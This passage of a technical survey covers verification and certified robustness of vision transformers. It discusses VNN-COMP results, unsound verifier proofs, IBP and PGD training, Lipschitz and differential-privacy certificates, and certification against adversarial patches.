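In 2023 the vision transformer benchmark was one of ten that counted towards the overall score. The organisers introduced two tracks in 2024. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if fewer do but at least one does. The vision transformers were in the extended track in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In the table, "unsolved" means the rest of the 200 instances.

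| Year and track | Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, single track | Marabou (later found unsound) | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 79 | 0 | 121 |
| 2024, extended track | α,β-CROWN | 84 | 0 | 116 |
| | NeuralSAT | 11 | 0 | 189 |
| 2025, extended track | α,β-CROWN | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| | PyRAT | 83 | 0 | 117 |
| | NeuralSAT | 67 | 0 | 133 |

The scores are on filtered instances, so the best result, 125 of 200, is not a certified accuracy of 62.5%. The counts also combine the two networks. A total of 125 could be about 62 images for each network, or 100 for one and 25 for the other, so it does not show the effect of the third layer.

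NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines bounds on the network with techniques from logic solvers, which learn from combinations of cases they have already ruled out. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, mainly uses zonotopes. It ran without a graphics processor, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used one. PyRAT proved 83 instances, whereas DeepT, another zonotope method, proved only 2 of the 300 filtered instances in Shi and colleagues' experiments. This difference does not show that PyRAT's zonotopes are tighter than DeepT's, because the two sets of networks differ and PyRAT can also split problems into cases.

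Most of the teams missing from the table did not list the benchmark among those they entered, and some of their tools could not have handled it. FastBATLLNN, an entrant in 2023, verifies only one special type of network, and NeVer2, an entrant in 2024, supports only feedforward ReLU networks. PyRAT's team said it had entered every benchmark in 2024, but the results table for the vision transformers has no row for PyRAT. The tool may have been unable to load the networks, or it may have loaded them and solved nothing. The teams' lists are not fully reliable, since NeuralSAT's list for 2024 omits the benchmark even though the tool verified 11 instances from it.

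Attention alone does not explain why so many instances remain unsolved. Another benchmark in the competition contains networks that generate road images, and some of them are vision transformers. These transformers can have far more parameters than the CIFAR-10 models, but only five inputs vary. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved all 21 instances. The two benchmarks test different properties, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but splitting the ranges of five inputs is much more practical than splitting the ranges of 3,072 pixel values.

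### Changes in tools, instances and scoring

The descriptions of the networks, radius, filter, number of instances and time limit are the same in all three years, apart from added details of the attack. The images may have changed, however. In a benchmark on aircraft maintenance, the number of instances with a known counterexample went from 27 to 32 to 23 over the three years, although the total stayed at 62. The organisers evidently used new instances there, and they may have done the same for the vision transformers.

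If the images changed from one year to the next, chance alone could easily change a tool's count by about ten. The increase for α,β-CROWN from 79 to 84 is therefore too small to show that the tool improved. Its increase from 84 to 125 and NeuralSAT's from 11 to 67 are much too large to come from the choice of images alone.

PyRAT's appearance in 2025 probably also reflects a change in the tool. Its team's 2024 description lists dense, convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as examples of what it can verify, and the 2025 description adds transformers. NeuralSAT's 2025 description does not explain why the tool improved so much on this benchmark.

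Scoring did not affect the proof counts, but the benchmark scores are a misleading measure of progress because the organisers give the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and scale the others relative to it. α,β-CROWN's score rose from 39.5 in 2023 to 100 in 2024 with only five more proofs, because Marabou no longer took part in this benchmark. In 2024, the organisers also corrected the scores of NeuralSAT and another tool, CORA, after penalising correct answers that were in the wrong format. The correction did not change NeuralSAT's count of 11 proofs for the vision transformers.

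α,β-CROWN improved surprisingly little in 2024. Its team entered an early form of branch-and-bound for general nonlinearities in 2023 and the improved GenBaB in 2024. On Shi and colleagues' four models, the later version verified more than twice as many filtered instances as the early draft. The smaller gain in the competition may be due to its shorter time limit and different networks, or the version entered may have lacked some of the later improvements.

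### BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify

α,β-CROWN added two more methods during this period. BICCOS, which the team introduced in 2024, uses cases that branch-and-bound has already proved to tighten the bounds in other cases. Suppose the verifier proves the case in which ReLU 1 is on, ReLU 2 is off and ReLU 3 is on, and the proof also works without the condition on ReLU 1. Then no counterexample can have ReLU 2 off and ReLU 3 on. If z is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off, the verifier can add the constraint z₃ ≤ z₂ to all the remaining cases, including those with ReLU 1 off. The team says that BICCOS scales to large networks without an external solver for mixed-integer problems.

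Clip-and-Verify followed in 2025. It removes parts of a case that the current bounds have already proved safe, and uses what is left to tighten the ranges inside the network. The two-pixel network from the earlier sections shows why this can help. With a constant of 5 instead of 7 in the margin, the area rule gives

margin ≥ 17.5x₁ − 22.5x₂ + 5,

which can be as low as −1.5 when both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The first proof therefore fails. But a counterexample would need the right-hand side to be zero or less, which is possible only if x₁ is at most 0.486 and x₂ is at least 0.533. In this smaller box z₂ is always positive, so ReLU(z₂) equals z₂ exactly. With a slope of 0.75 for ReLU(z₁), the lower bound becomes 18.5 − 30x₂, which is at least 0.5. The verifier has completed the proof without splitting a ReLU.

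Shrinking the pixel box is harder for a real image. If the lower bound on the margin is −m, the verifier can shorten a pixel's range only if moving that pixel across its range changes the linear bound by more than m. With 3,072 pixel values, one value will rarely change the bound that much. Tightening the ranges of intermediate values may therefore be more useful for vision transformers.

Each team enters a complete tool, so the competition results do not measure the effect of either method on the vision transformers. α,β-CROWN completed 41 more proofs in the year Clip-and-Verify was introduced, but the timing alone doesn't show that Clip-and-Verify caused the increase. In its 2025 entry, the team gives a figure for Clip-and-Verify only for checking the stability of neural network controllers, where it reduced the problem size and running time by more than 50%.

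### Wrong proofs without penalties

No tool received a penalty on the vision transformer benchmark in any of the three years, although Marabou produced 200 unsound proofs. On these networks, Marabou propagated bounds and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. It treated an image as robust when Gurobi reported that no counterexample could exist. After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Gurobi could return this result even when a counterexample was expected.

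Many of Marabou's 200 answers may still have been correct, because PGD had failed on all of these images, but Marabou's proofs gave no reason to believe them. Marabou finished second overall with 594.1 points, 100 of them from this benchmark. Without those 100 points, it would have fallen to fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

The filter makes such errors hard to catch. A program that answered "verified" for every image without doing any calculation would have scored the full 2,000 points in each year, because no tool found a counterexample. In the α,β-CROWN team's CIFAR-100 benchmark for convolutional networks, about 18% of instances have adversarial examples, which the team kept to help expose unsound tools. If the same share of the 200 vision transformer instances had counterexamples and another tool found them, the program would have given 36 wrong answers and scored −3,760 points. Brix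 and colleagues include the proposers' warning that the vision transformer benchmark may not reveal soundness problems, and refer readers to the test by Zhou and colleagues.

That test includes vision transformers and exposed bugs in Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The competition adopted a version of it in 2025, but this version used only a feedforward network with linear, convolutional and ReLU layers, so it cannot expose errors in the code that bounds softmax or the products in attention.

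All 50 instances in the competition version have a counterexample, yet NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results under two rules. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers reran it, and the false proofs earned 10 points each. Under the second rule, which allowed a tolerance of 0.000001, the same answers counted as errors, and the scores fell from 420 to −1,500 for NeuralSAT and from 180 to −2,700 for CORA. The organisers had noticed that rounding could make a counterexample work on one machine but not on another, which probably explains why the strict rule missed the errors.

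The vision transformer results were the same under both rules because no tool reported a counterexample on that benchmark. NeuralSAT's errors on the simpler network are still a reason for caution about its 67 vision transformer proofs, because the same code may have contributed to both. On the simpler network, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances. PyRAT has no result on that network, although its team says the tool accounts for floating-point rounding.

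## How training changes what can be certified

The CIFAR-10 transformers in the competition and in the branch-and-bound experiments were all trained on images perturbed by PGD. Ordinary training would have left almost no robust predictions for the verifiers to certify. *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) reports on two ordinarily trained six-layer vision transformers. One classifies 98.6% of MNIST images correctly and the other 81.4% of CIFAR-10 images, but both have a certified accuracy of zero.

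Real fragility explains part of this failure. PGD attacks cut the accuracy of the MNIST model to 63.4% and that of the CIFAR-10 model to 33.7%. But the attacks failed on most of the MNIST images, and none of those images were certified. They weren't certified because the bound on how fast the class scores can change was too high, about ten trillion times the bound for a certifiable version of the same model. Training can therefore help by raising the true margins or by making the network easier to bound.

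### PGD training

PGD training raises the margins. For each training image, the trainer runs the attack to find a nearby image with a high loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image. The attack finds a high-loss image in the box but not necessarily the worst one, so the trainer minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity.

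This loss does not depend on a verifier's bounds. PGD training helps verification mainly because a larger margin leaves more room for looseness in those bounds. In the earlier example of a failed proof, the verifier's lower bound was 1.8 below the true smallest margin of 0.4. If training raises that margin to 2 and the looseness stays the same, the lower bound becomes 0.2 and the proof succeeds.

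The looseness of the bounds can also differ greatly between models that resist attacks about equally well. Among Wei and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST models, the large model resisted slightly more attacks than the small one at a perturbation size of 5/256, but the standard linear bounds certified only about a fifth as many of its images.

### IBP training

IBP training puts the verifier's bounds into the loss. At each training step, the trainer passes the pixel intervals through the network and obtains a lower and an upper limit for every class score. It then builds a worst-case set of scores from the lower limit of the correct class, f̲ₜ, and the upper limits of the rivals, f̅ᵣ, and calculates the usual classification loss:

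loss = −log[ exp(f̲ₜ) / (exp(f̲ₜ) + Σᵣ exp(f̅ᵣ)) ].

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the box of allowed perturbed images, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) training minimises a lower bound. IBP training usually adds an ordinary or PGD loss to preserve accuracy.

In the earlier example, the rival is always exactly one point behind. If there are no other rivals, the true loss is 0.31 everywhere in the box, but the intervals give worst-case scores of 3 for the correct class and 6 for the rival, which produce a loss of 3.05. PGD training would have little to improve, but IBP training would keep narrowing the intervals even though the network is already robust.

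*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) gives an example of a two-layer network whose smallest margin is 0.3. The tightest possible intervals for the two outputs would be enough to prove robustness. But IBP encloses each layer's outputs in a box before passing them on, and the resulting errors add up, giving a lower bound of −0.6 on the margin.

Training changes how much such errors matter. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) describes IBP training as optimising a different network that includes the interval calculation. In this network, whether a neuron counts as active depends on its bounds rather than its ordinary value. Under the conditions of the paper's convergence proof, IBP's certified accuracy after training closely reflects the network's true robustness. The proof does not cover attention. For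 an IBP-trained convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 50.0% at ε = 2/255, only five percentage points below its accuracy under PGD.

### What intervals demand of attention

For a transformer, the first requirement is narrow score intervals. If the widest score interval in a row has width w, every attention weight in that row stays within a factor of eʷ of its value at the midpoint of the score box. Ataei uses this limit to bound attention patterns. In the earlier 16-token example, w is 0.60 at ε = 1/255, so the factor is 1.8.

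IBP training can narrow the intervals by shrinking the query and key weights. Halving both in that example reduces w to 0.15 and the factor to 1.16, but it also shrinks the scores to a quarter of their size. A token whose score is 2 points above another's receives 7.4 times as much weight before the change and only 1.6 times as much afterwards. Attention would therefore move towards a plain average of the tokens, and the model would lose some of its ability to select useful parts of the image.

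The interval formula for softmax also affects what the model learns. If training bounds the numerator and the sum separately, the loss penalizes the model for attention weights that cannot occur, such as the 7.7 in the earlier example. Computing the bound with one score high and all the others low avoids this with little extra computation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tightens a different softmax bound by dividing the range of each score into P pieces, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/P². That suits the analysis of a finished network, but training would have to repeat the extra work at every step.

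Normalisation can undo all of this if it divides by a standard deviation, because the intervals become enormous once the lower bound on the variance reaches zero. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) had the same problem when they trained a network with bounded sensitivity in *LipShiFT*, so they replaced the normalisation with one that subtracts the mean and applies a learned scale without dividing by the standard deviation.

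### The missing IBP results

The competition's IBP_3_3_8 appears to be the only vision transformer with a published record of IBP training, though IBP played a smaller role than the name suggests, since the interval term had a weight of only 0.01. Brix and colleagues report 62.21% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. The network's certified accuracy over the full test set is unknown because the competition published only combined counts on filtered instances. Comparing it with the competition's other network does not isolate the interval term's effect, because the two also differ in depth, image patch size and training radius.

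No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report certified accuracy over a full test set for an IBP-trained vision transformer, even though software for certified training of transformers exists. The bound propagation library auto_LiRPA documents one example, but it classifies the sentiment of text in which an attacker may substitute words. A fair test on images would also need careful tuning. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) found that researchers often compared certified training methods under different schedules and with poorly tuned settings.

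### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Gupta and Verma's method, CertViT, limits the sensitivity of the whole network instead of following one box through it. A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how much the output can change per unit of input change:

‖f(x + z) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖z‖₂ for every image x and every change z.

The subscript 2 denotes Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it can change by at most √2·L per unit. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate:

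certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

Once L is known, this takes a single run of the network. Gupta and Verma do not write out their formula, but they calculate certified accuracy strictly, counting misclassified images as uncertified.

The simplest limit on L is the product of the limits for the layers. For a linear layer, the limit is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. CertViT starts from a trained network and reduces these norms as follows:

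1. It runs the training images through the network and records the inputs and outputs of every layer.
2. For each layer, it moves every weight towards zero by an amount β, which removes many small weights.
3. It projects the weights onto the set of matrices that still reproduce the recorded outputs within a tolerance η. If Ŵ is the current matrix and W the shrunken one, the projection starts from 2W − Ŵ.
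4. It updates the current matrix by a multiple λ of the difference between the shrunken and the projected matrix, and returns to step 2.
5. After treating all the layers, it fine-tunes the whole network to recover lost accuracy.

Steps 2 to 4 follow the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, a standard method for balancing an objective against a constraint. The objective here is the sum of the absolute weights, which the spectral norm can never exceed. A small sum therefore guarantees a small norm, but the method may also shrink weights that have little effect on the norm. Each layer needs only its own recorded data, so the method can run on all layers in parallel.

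### CertViT beside convolutional networks

Gupta and Verma applied CertViT to convolutional networks as well as vision transformers. They compared it with BCP, GloRo and Local-Lip, three earlier methods for training convolutional networks with bounded sensitivity. In the table, 4C3F means four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The MNIST transformer has 1.1 million parameters and 7 × 7 image patches, and the CIFAR-10 transformer has 4.1 million parameters and 4 × 4 patches. The convolutional networks have 2.0 to 2.5 million parameters.

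| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Network | Method | Accuracy | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy | Limit on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | 4C3F | BCP | 92.4% | 65.8% | 44.9% | 6.9 |
| | 4C3F | GloRo | 97.0% | 68.9% | 50.1% | 2.3 |
| | 4C3F | Local-Lip | 96.2% | 78.2% | 55.8% | 0.7 |
| | 4C3F | CertViT | 98.2% | 82.9% | 61.3% | 0.8 |
| | ViT, 6 layers | Ordinary | 98.6% | 63.4% | 0.0% | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
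| | ViT, 6 layers | CertViT | 97.8% | 64.2% | 54.5% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 4C3F | BCP | 64.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 5.7 |
| | 4C3F | GloRo | 73.2% | 66.3% | 49.0% | 6.3 |
| | 4C3F | Local-Lip | 75.7% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 2.5 |
| | 4C3F | CertViT | 81.2% | 69.8% | 69.1% | 1.9 |
| | 6C2F | BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 11.35 |
| | 6C2F | GloRo | 70.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% | 9.21 |
| | 6C2F | Local-Lip | 69.8% | 64.3% | 54.1% | 7.89 |
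| | 6C2F | CertViT | 82.1% | 63.2% | 57.3% | 6.12 |
| | ViT, 6 layers | Ordinary | 81.4% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| | ViT, 6 layers | CertViT | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% | 9.1 |

On MNIST, CertViT barely changes the transformer's accuracy under PGD but raises its certified accuracy from zero to 54.5%. Almost all of the gain comes from making the network easier to bound, which is the opposite of what PGD training is designed to do. The convolutional network trained with the same method is still seven points ahead. On CIFAR-10, the two convolutional networks lead the transformer by 24 and 36 points.

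CertViT's lead over the older methods is less certain. Menon and colleagues list certified accuracies of 60.0% for GloRo and 60.7% for Local-Lip on the 6C2F network at the same radius. Both figures are higher than the results Gupta and Verma report for those methods and the 57.3% they report for CertViT.

The Euclidean radii can't be used as values of ε. A distance of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 36 brightness steps, but all 3,072 values by only 0.65 steps each, so the certificate does not cover the box with ε = 1/255. The MNIST radius of 1.58 is much larger relative to the image and covers every change of up to 0.056 in each of the 784 pixels. If the MNIST certificates are valid, they are remarkable, since Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified only about 11% of all images for their ten-digit attention model at ε = 0.02.

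### Is the bound valid?

A Lipschitz certificate is sound only if L is an upper limit on how fast the output can change. Dot-product attention, which most vision transformers use, has no such limit if its inputs are unbounded. Suppose the tokens are three numbers, 0, R and −R, and the queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. The first token's query is zero, so it gives each token a weight of one third and its output is zero. A small increase in this token raises its score with R and lowers its score with −R. The output then changes at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100.

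This growth comes from multiplying one token by another, not from softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's output never changes by more than half the change in its input, and no measurement on the attention scores of three large vision transformers exceeded that limit.

Pixel values between 0 and 1 do keep the tokens within a bounded range, so a finite constant exists for images even with dot-product attention. But it depends on how large the tokens can become in each layer, and multiplying fixed limits for the layers ignores this. Gupta and Verma instead change the model. They use L2 attention, an earlier design by Kim and colleagues in which a score depends on the distance between a query and a key:

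sᵢⱼ = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d.

This layer has a finite limit only if each head uses the same matrix for queries and keys. In the example with three tokens, the two distant tokens now lose almost all their weight as R grows, and the rate of change never exceeds about 1.7. The limit for L2 attention still depends on the size of the input, and Menon and colleagues point out that this makes a tight bound hard to obtain.

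The certificates in the table therefore apply to modified transformers, and even for those the published argument has gaps. The most serious is that Gupta and Verma never explain how they bound layer normalisation. The standard implementation they built on includes it, and they describe replacing only the linear, convolutional and attention layers. The output of layer normalisation can change up to 1,000 times as fast as its input if the constant in the denominator is 10⁻⁶. That is hard to reconcile with a limit of 1.2 for six layers, unless the model left the normalisation out or kept its learned scales extremely small.

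Two smaller problems affect the other layers. Gupta and Verma take 1.12 as the upper limit on GeLU's slope, but the slope reaches about 1.129, so over six layers their overall limit is about 5% too low. They also estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a limit that is too low. Certified accuracy is below PGD accuracy in every row of the table, as it must be, but this comparison would not reveal false certificates for images that the attack failed to break.

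Menon and colleagues avoid the problem of attention by replacing it, in LipShiFT, with an operation that mixes image regions by shifting parts of the data to neighbouring positions. LipShiFT has 49 million parameters and a certified accuracy of 63.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, or 65.2% with additional generated training images. This is almost twice the figure for CertViT's transformer, but without attention LipShiFT is not a vision transformer in the usual sense.

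### Certificates from random noise

In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (September 2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues tried to certify a transformer without bounding attention. They adapted PixelDP, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages the resulting predictions. Its guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a small change in a random calculation's input can change the probabilities of its results.

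The noise enters directly after the patch embedding. This step is linear, and the trainer rescales its matrix after every update so that its spectral norm is one. Two images at a Euclidean distance of at most r then produce tokens that are also at most r apart. With enough noise, any result T has similar probabilities for both images:

Pr[result T for x] ≤ e^γ · Pr[result T for x′] + δ.

Smaller values of γ and δ mean a stronger guarantee. No later calculation can weaken this guarantee, however sensitive attention, softmax and normalisation are.

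Let pₜ be the probability that the noisy network predicts class t, and pᵣ the probability for a rival. An attack can lower pₜ to no less than (pₜ − δ)/e^γ and raise pᵣ to no more than e^γ·pᵣ + δ. The predicted class is therefore safe if

pₜ > e^(2γ)·pᵣ + (1 + e^γ)·δ for every rival r.

Yan and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 300 noise draws per image. They use a lower confidence limit for pₜ and upper limits for the rivals, with 95% overall confidence. In their main setting, δ is 0.05 and γ is 1 at a radius of 0.1. If a rival's upper limit is 10%, the predicted class needs a probability of more than 40% at radius 0.05 and more than 92% at radius 0.1.

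ViT-Tiny, a small standard transformer, here with 4 × 4 image patches, classifies 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without noise. With a single draw of Gaussian noise calibrated for a radius of 0.1, its accuracy falls to 70.2%, while that of ResNet-50, a much larger convolutional network, falls only from 94.5% to 83.0%.

The original PixelDP also allows Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. On the transformer, this version reached only 28.9% accuracy even at the smallest noise setting. Yan and colleagues traced the low accuracy to the rule for rescaling the embedding. The rule adds up weights from all positions in an image patch, although a given pixel occupies only one of them. This made the image signal about 123 times weaker than rescaling by the spectral norm would have. With the spectral norm, accuracy rose to 85.5%, and a different privacy bound made certificates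 possible for this version too.

The next table gives the certified accuracy of ViT-Tiny models on CIFAR-10 at several Euclidean radii. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Noise and training | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian after the embedding, no attacks in training | – | – | 45.0% | 32.7% |
| Gaussian after the embedding, PGD training | – | – | 53.3% | 43.4% |
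| Gaussian after the embedding, longer training without attacks | – | – | 57.7% | 45.3% |
| Laplace after the embedding, spectral rescaling | 69.3% | 64.4% | 51.7% | – |
| Gaussian on the pixels (randomised smoothing) | 77.6% | 77.0% | 75.8% | – |

The first two rows use the same noise and certificate formula and differ only in whether training used PGD attacks. PGD training added 8.3 points at radius 0.05 and 10.7 at 0.1, and it can only have done so by making the correct class win more often under noise. The third row shows that a longer and better training schedule helps even more. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

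Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the pixels, does much better than PixelDP in the last two rows, although both models predict about 81% of images correctly. It has a tighter certificate for this kind of noise. Yan and colleagues say they did not aim to beat it, and that PixelDP's advantage is that it can add noise inside the network. That freedom is limited in a transformer. When they moved the noise behind the first attention block, the model learned to ignore it and accuracy stayed high, but they had no sensitivity bound at that point and so no certificate.

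Unlike the output of a sound verifier, a PixelDP certificate applies to an averaged prediction and depends on sampling. A user who runs the network once with one noise draw therefore doesn't have the guarantee, and the procedure may wrongly certify an image with a probability of up to 5%. Taking more samples can produce more certificates without changing the network. For the Laplace model, going from 300 to 1,000 draws raised certified accuracy at radius 0.05 from 51.7% to 56.3%.

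Noise also reduces the resistance to attack that PGD training provides. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, a PGD-trained ViT-Tiny had 52.3% accuracy without noise and 41.5% with it at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Only the version with noise has certificates, which cover 43.4% of images at a radius of 0.1 and none at 0.2.

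## Perturbations confined to an image region

All the certificates described so far cover changes anywhere in the image. An attacker who can alter only one region may be able to change the pixels there much more.

### Image patches, token vectors and adversarial patches

In the mildest version, each pixel value in one image patch can change by at most ε and the rest of the image stays fixed. If a CIFAR-10 image is divided into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, 192 of its 3,072 values can change. A certificate for changes of up to ε to every pixel value in the image already covers this case, so a separate proof is useful only if it holds for a larger ε.

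Verifiers for text usually perturb vectors instead. In 2020, Shi and colleagues let the vector of each word in a chosen set move by at most ε and kept the other vectors fixed. Liu and colleagues still use this kind of perturbation in 2026 and justify it with attacks that replace words with synonyms. The same calculation works for one token of a vision transformer, but an attacker can change a token only through its pixels, and many changes to the vector don't correspond to any image. For example, a 4 × 4 grey image patch has 16 pixel values, so if its token has 32 coordinates, the pixels can move the token in at most 16 independent directions. Even when the token has fewer coordinates than the patch has pixel values, a given change may require pixel values below 0 or above 1.

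A failed proof for token changes is therefore only weak evidence that the model is vulnerable to pixel changes, but a successful proof also covers pixel changes if its radius is large enough. If the absolute weights from the pixels to each token coordinate add up to 10, changing each pixel by up to 1/255 moves each coordinate by at most about 0.039. A certificate that allows every coordinate to move by up to 0.04 covers all of these images.

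In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker chooses where to put the patch and can set each pixel inside it to any value between 0 and 1, with no ε limiting the change. Of the three threat models, this is the closest to a physical attack, such as a sticker on a road sign. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a certificate for a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside the square, because the attacker may leave some of the pixels unchanged.

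### From a few tokens to all of them

The top-left corner of a 5 × 5 adversarial patch can lie in any of 28 rows and 28 columns of a 32 × 32 image, which gives 784 positions. With 8 × 8 image patches, the adversarial patch crosses a border between columns of image patches in 12 of its 28 horizontal positions, and a border between rows in 12 of its 28 vertical positions. It therefore touches one, two or four of the 16 tokens.

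| Adversarial patch | Positions | Touching one token | Touching two | Touching four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 961 | 784 | 168 | 9 |
| 4 × 4 | 841 | 400 | 360 | 81 |
| 5 × 5 | 784 | 256 | 384 | 144 |

Only the touched tokens are uncertain at the start. But in the first attention layer, every token compares its query with the touched tokens' keys and mixes in some of their values, so all 16 tokens are uncertain after one layer. In a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the affected area grows more slowly, from 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 and then 9 × 9.

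The first layer is still easier to bound than under an all-pixel perturbation. For each coordinate of an attention head, the layer computes 256 products of a query entry and a key entry, and 256 products of an attention weight and a value entry. If all pixels can change, both factors vary in all 512 products. If only one token changes, both vary in 17: the product of that token's query and its own key, and the 16 products that contain its value. If four tokens change, both vary in 80. The other products have at least one fixed factor, so they are linear and need no approximation. In the second layer, both factors vary in all 512 products again.

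The queries of untouched tokens also stay fixed in the first layer. So when only one token is touched, the polynomial-time case in Ataei's analysis applies to 15 of the 16 attention rows.

When ε is small, the uncertainty that reaches the other tokens is small too. In the earlier attention head example, every coordinate is 1 and every attention weight is 0.0625. If one image patch changes by at most 1/255, an untouched token's attention weight on that patch stays between 0.054 and 0.072, and each of the token's output coordinates moves by at most 0.0027. When all pixels can change, the output can move by 0.038, about 14 times as much.

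A single run of bound propagation can also cover small changes to any one of the 16 image patches. Suppose the verifier calculates every intermediate range so that it holds whichever image patch changes, and obtains margin ≥ A·x + c. If A_g contains the coefficients for image patch g, the worst case is

A·x₀ − ε · max_g ‖A_g‖₁ + c.

For an all-pixel perturbation, the verifier has to subtract ε times the sum of these 16 norms instead of ε times the largest. If the norms are all equal, the amount subtracted is 16 times as large.

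### Why free pixels defeat the bounds

A 5 × 5 adversarial patch can change only 75 of the 3,072 input values, or 2.4%, but it can set each of them anywhere from 0 to 1. In the example, the absolute weights average 0.05. If the changed pixels all lie in one image patch and were originally mid-grey, each query, key and value coordinate of that patch's token can move by up to 75 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.875 in either direction, which gives it a range of −0.875 to 2.875. Changing all 192 values in the image patch would produce a range this wide only if each value could change by about 50 brightness steps.

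For the original image, an untouched token's score for this key is 4. If the 16 key coordinates can rise and fall together, the score ranges from −3.5 to 11.5, while the other 15 scores in the row stay at 4. The touched token's attention weight can then range from 0.00004 to 0.99. The output coordinates of every untouched token range from −0.86 to 2.86, so after one layer the other 15 tokens are almost as uncertain as the touched one.

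Part of this uncertainty is real, because an adversarial patch may be able to attract nearly all the attention. But the linear bounds also add a lot of uncertainty. The upper line for the exponential is about 900 times too high in the middle of this score range, compared with 4.6% too high for an all-pixel change of 1/255. For the touched token's score with itself, the largest gap between a query-key product and its plane grows from 0.006 to 14. The second layer's bounds then start from these ranges.

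CROWN bounds can fail under changes much smaller than those possible when a pixel can take any value. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's 16-token model for zeros and ones, the average lower bound fell from 1.9 at ε = 0.02 to −74.5 at ε = 0.05. Those perturbations applied to all pixels, but a free pixel that starts at mid-grey can change by ten times the larger radius.

A better approximation may not be enough. Free pixels can change attention scores by many points, and Ataei proves that even approximating an attention head's worst case is intractable in general once the query varies and the scores can change by a constant amount.

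The verifier must also repeat the proof for every position, because a single box covering all 784 positions would let every pixel vary, and no useful classifier gives the same answer for all possible images. With a limit of 300 seconds per position, as in the GenBaB experiments, one image could take 65 hours.

### Interval certificates for convolutional networks

Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified defence against adversarial patches after breaking two defences without guarantees. Both tried to detect and suppress suspicious parts of an image before classification. On ImageNet, with adversarial patches of 42 × 42 pixels, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% for one defence and from 56% to 13% for the other once the attacks took the defences into account.

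The certificates use interval bound propagation (IBP). For each possible position of the adversarial patch, the verifier allows the pixels inside the patch to take any value in [0, 1] and fixes all other pixels at their original values. It certifies the image only if the proof succeeds at every position. Training minimises a loss based on the worst bounds over all positions.

Training the largest network on all positions would have taken about 15 days, so Chiang and colleagues trained it on 10 or 20 positions per image. They chose some at random and others with a second network that predicted where the bounds would be worst. Certification still covered every position. The table shows some of their results.

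| Dataset and adversarial patch | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 2 | 4 convolutional layers | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 4 convolutional layers | 90.0% | 59.7% |
| | Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 94.0% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | 4 convolutional layers | 49.6% | 41.6% |
| | 5 wide convolutional layers | 65.8% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 4 convolutional layers | 34.0% | 25.0% |
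| | 5 wide convolutional layers | 47.8% | 30.3% |

Chiang and colleagues give a sample size of 400 images for their attacks but do not give one for their certificates. They report many certified accuracies to a hundredth of a percentage point, which suggests that they used the full test sets of 10,000 images.

Interval bounds can still be useful when an attacker can set pixels to any value, provided the network is trained for this. On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 adversarial patches, one interval-trained network had 33.9% accuracy on clean images, 29.1% under attack and a certified accuracy of 24.9%. The training reduced accuracy on clean images. Undefended networks classified 66.5% of these correctly, but only 0.4% under attack.

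No published study appears to report bound-propagation certificates against adversarial patches for a vision transformer. The obvious approach would be to train a transformer with intervals in the same way, but there is little experience with such training even for all-pixel perturbations. Mao and colleagues write in 2025 that existing certified training algorithms only handle perturbations defined by a limit on the change to each pixel. This overlooks Chiang and colleagues' method, but it reflects how little researchers in certified training have studied adversarial patches since then.

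### One proof for all positions

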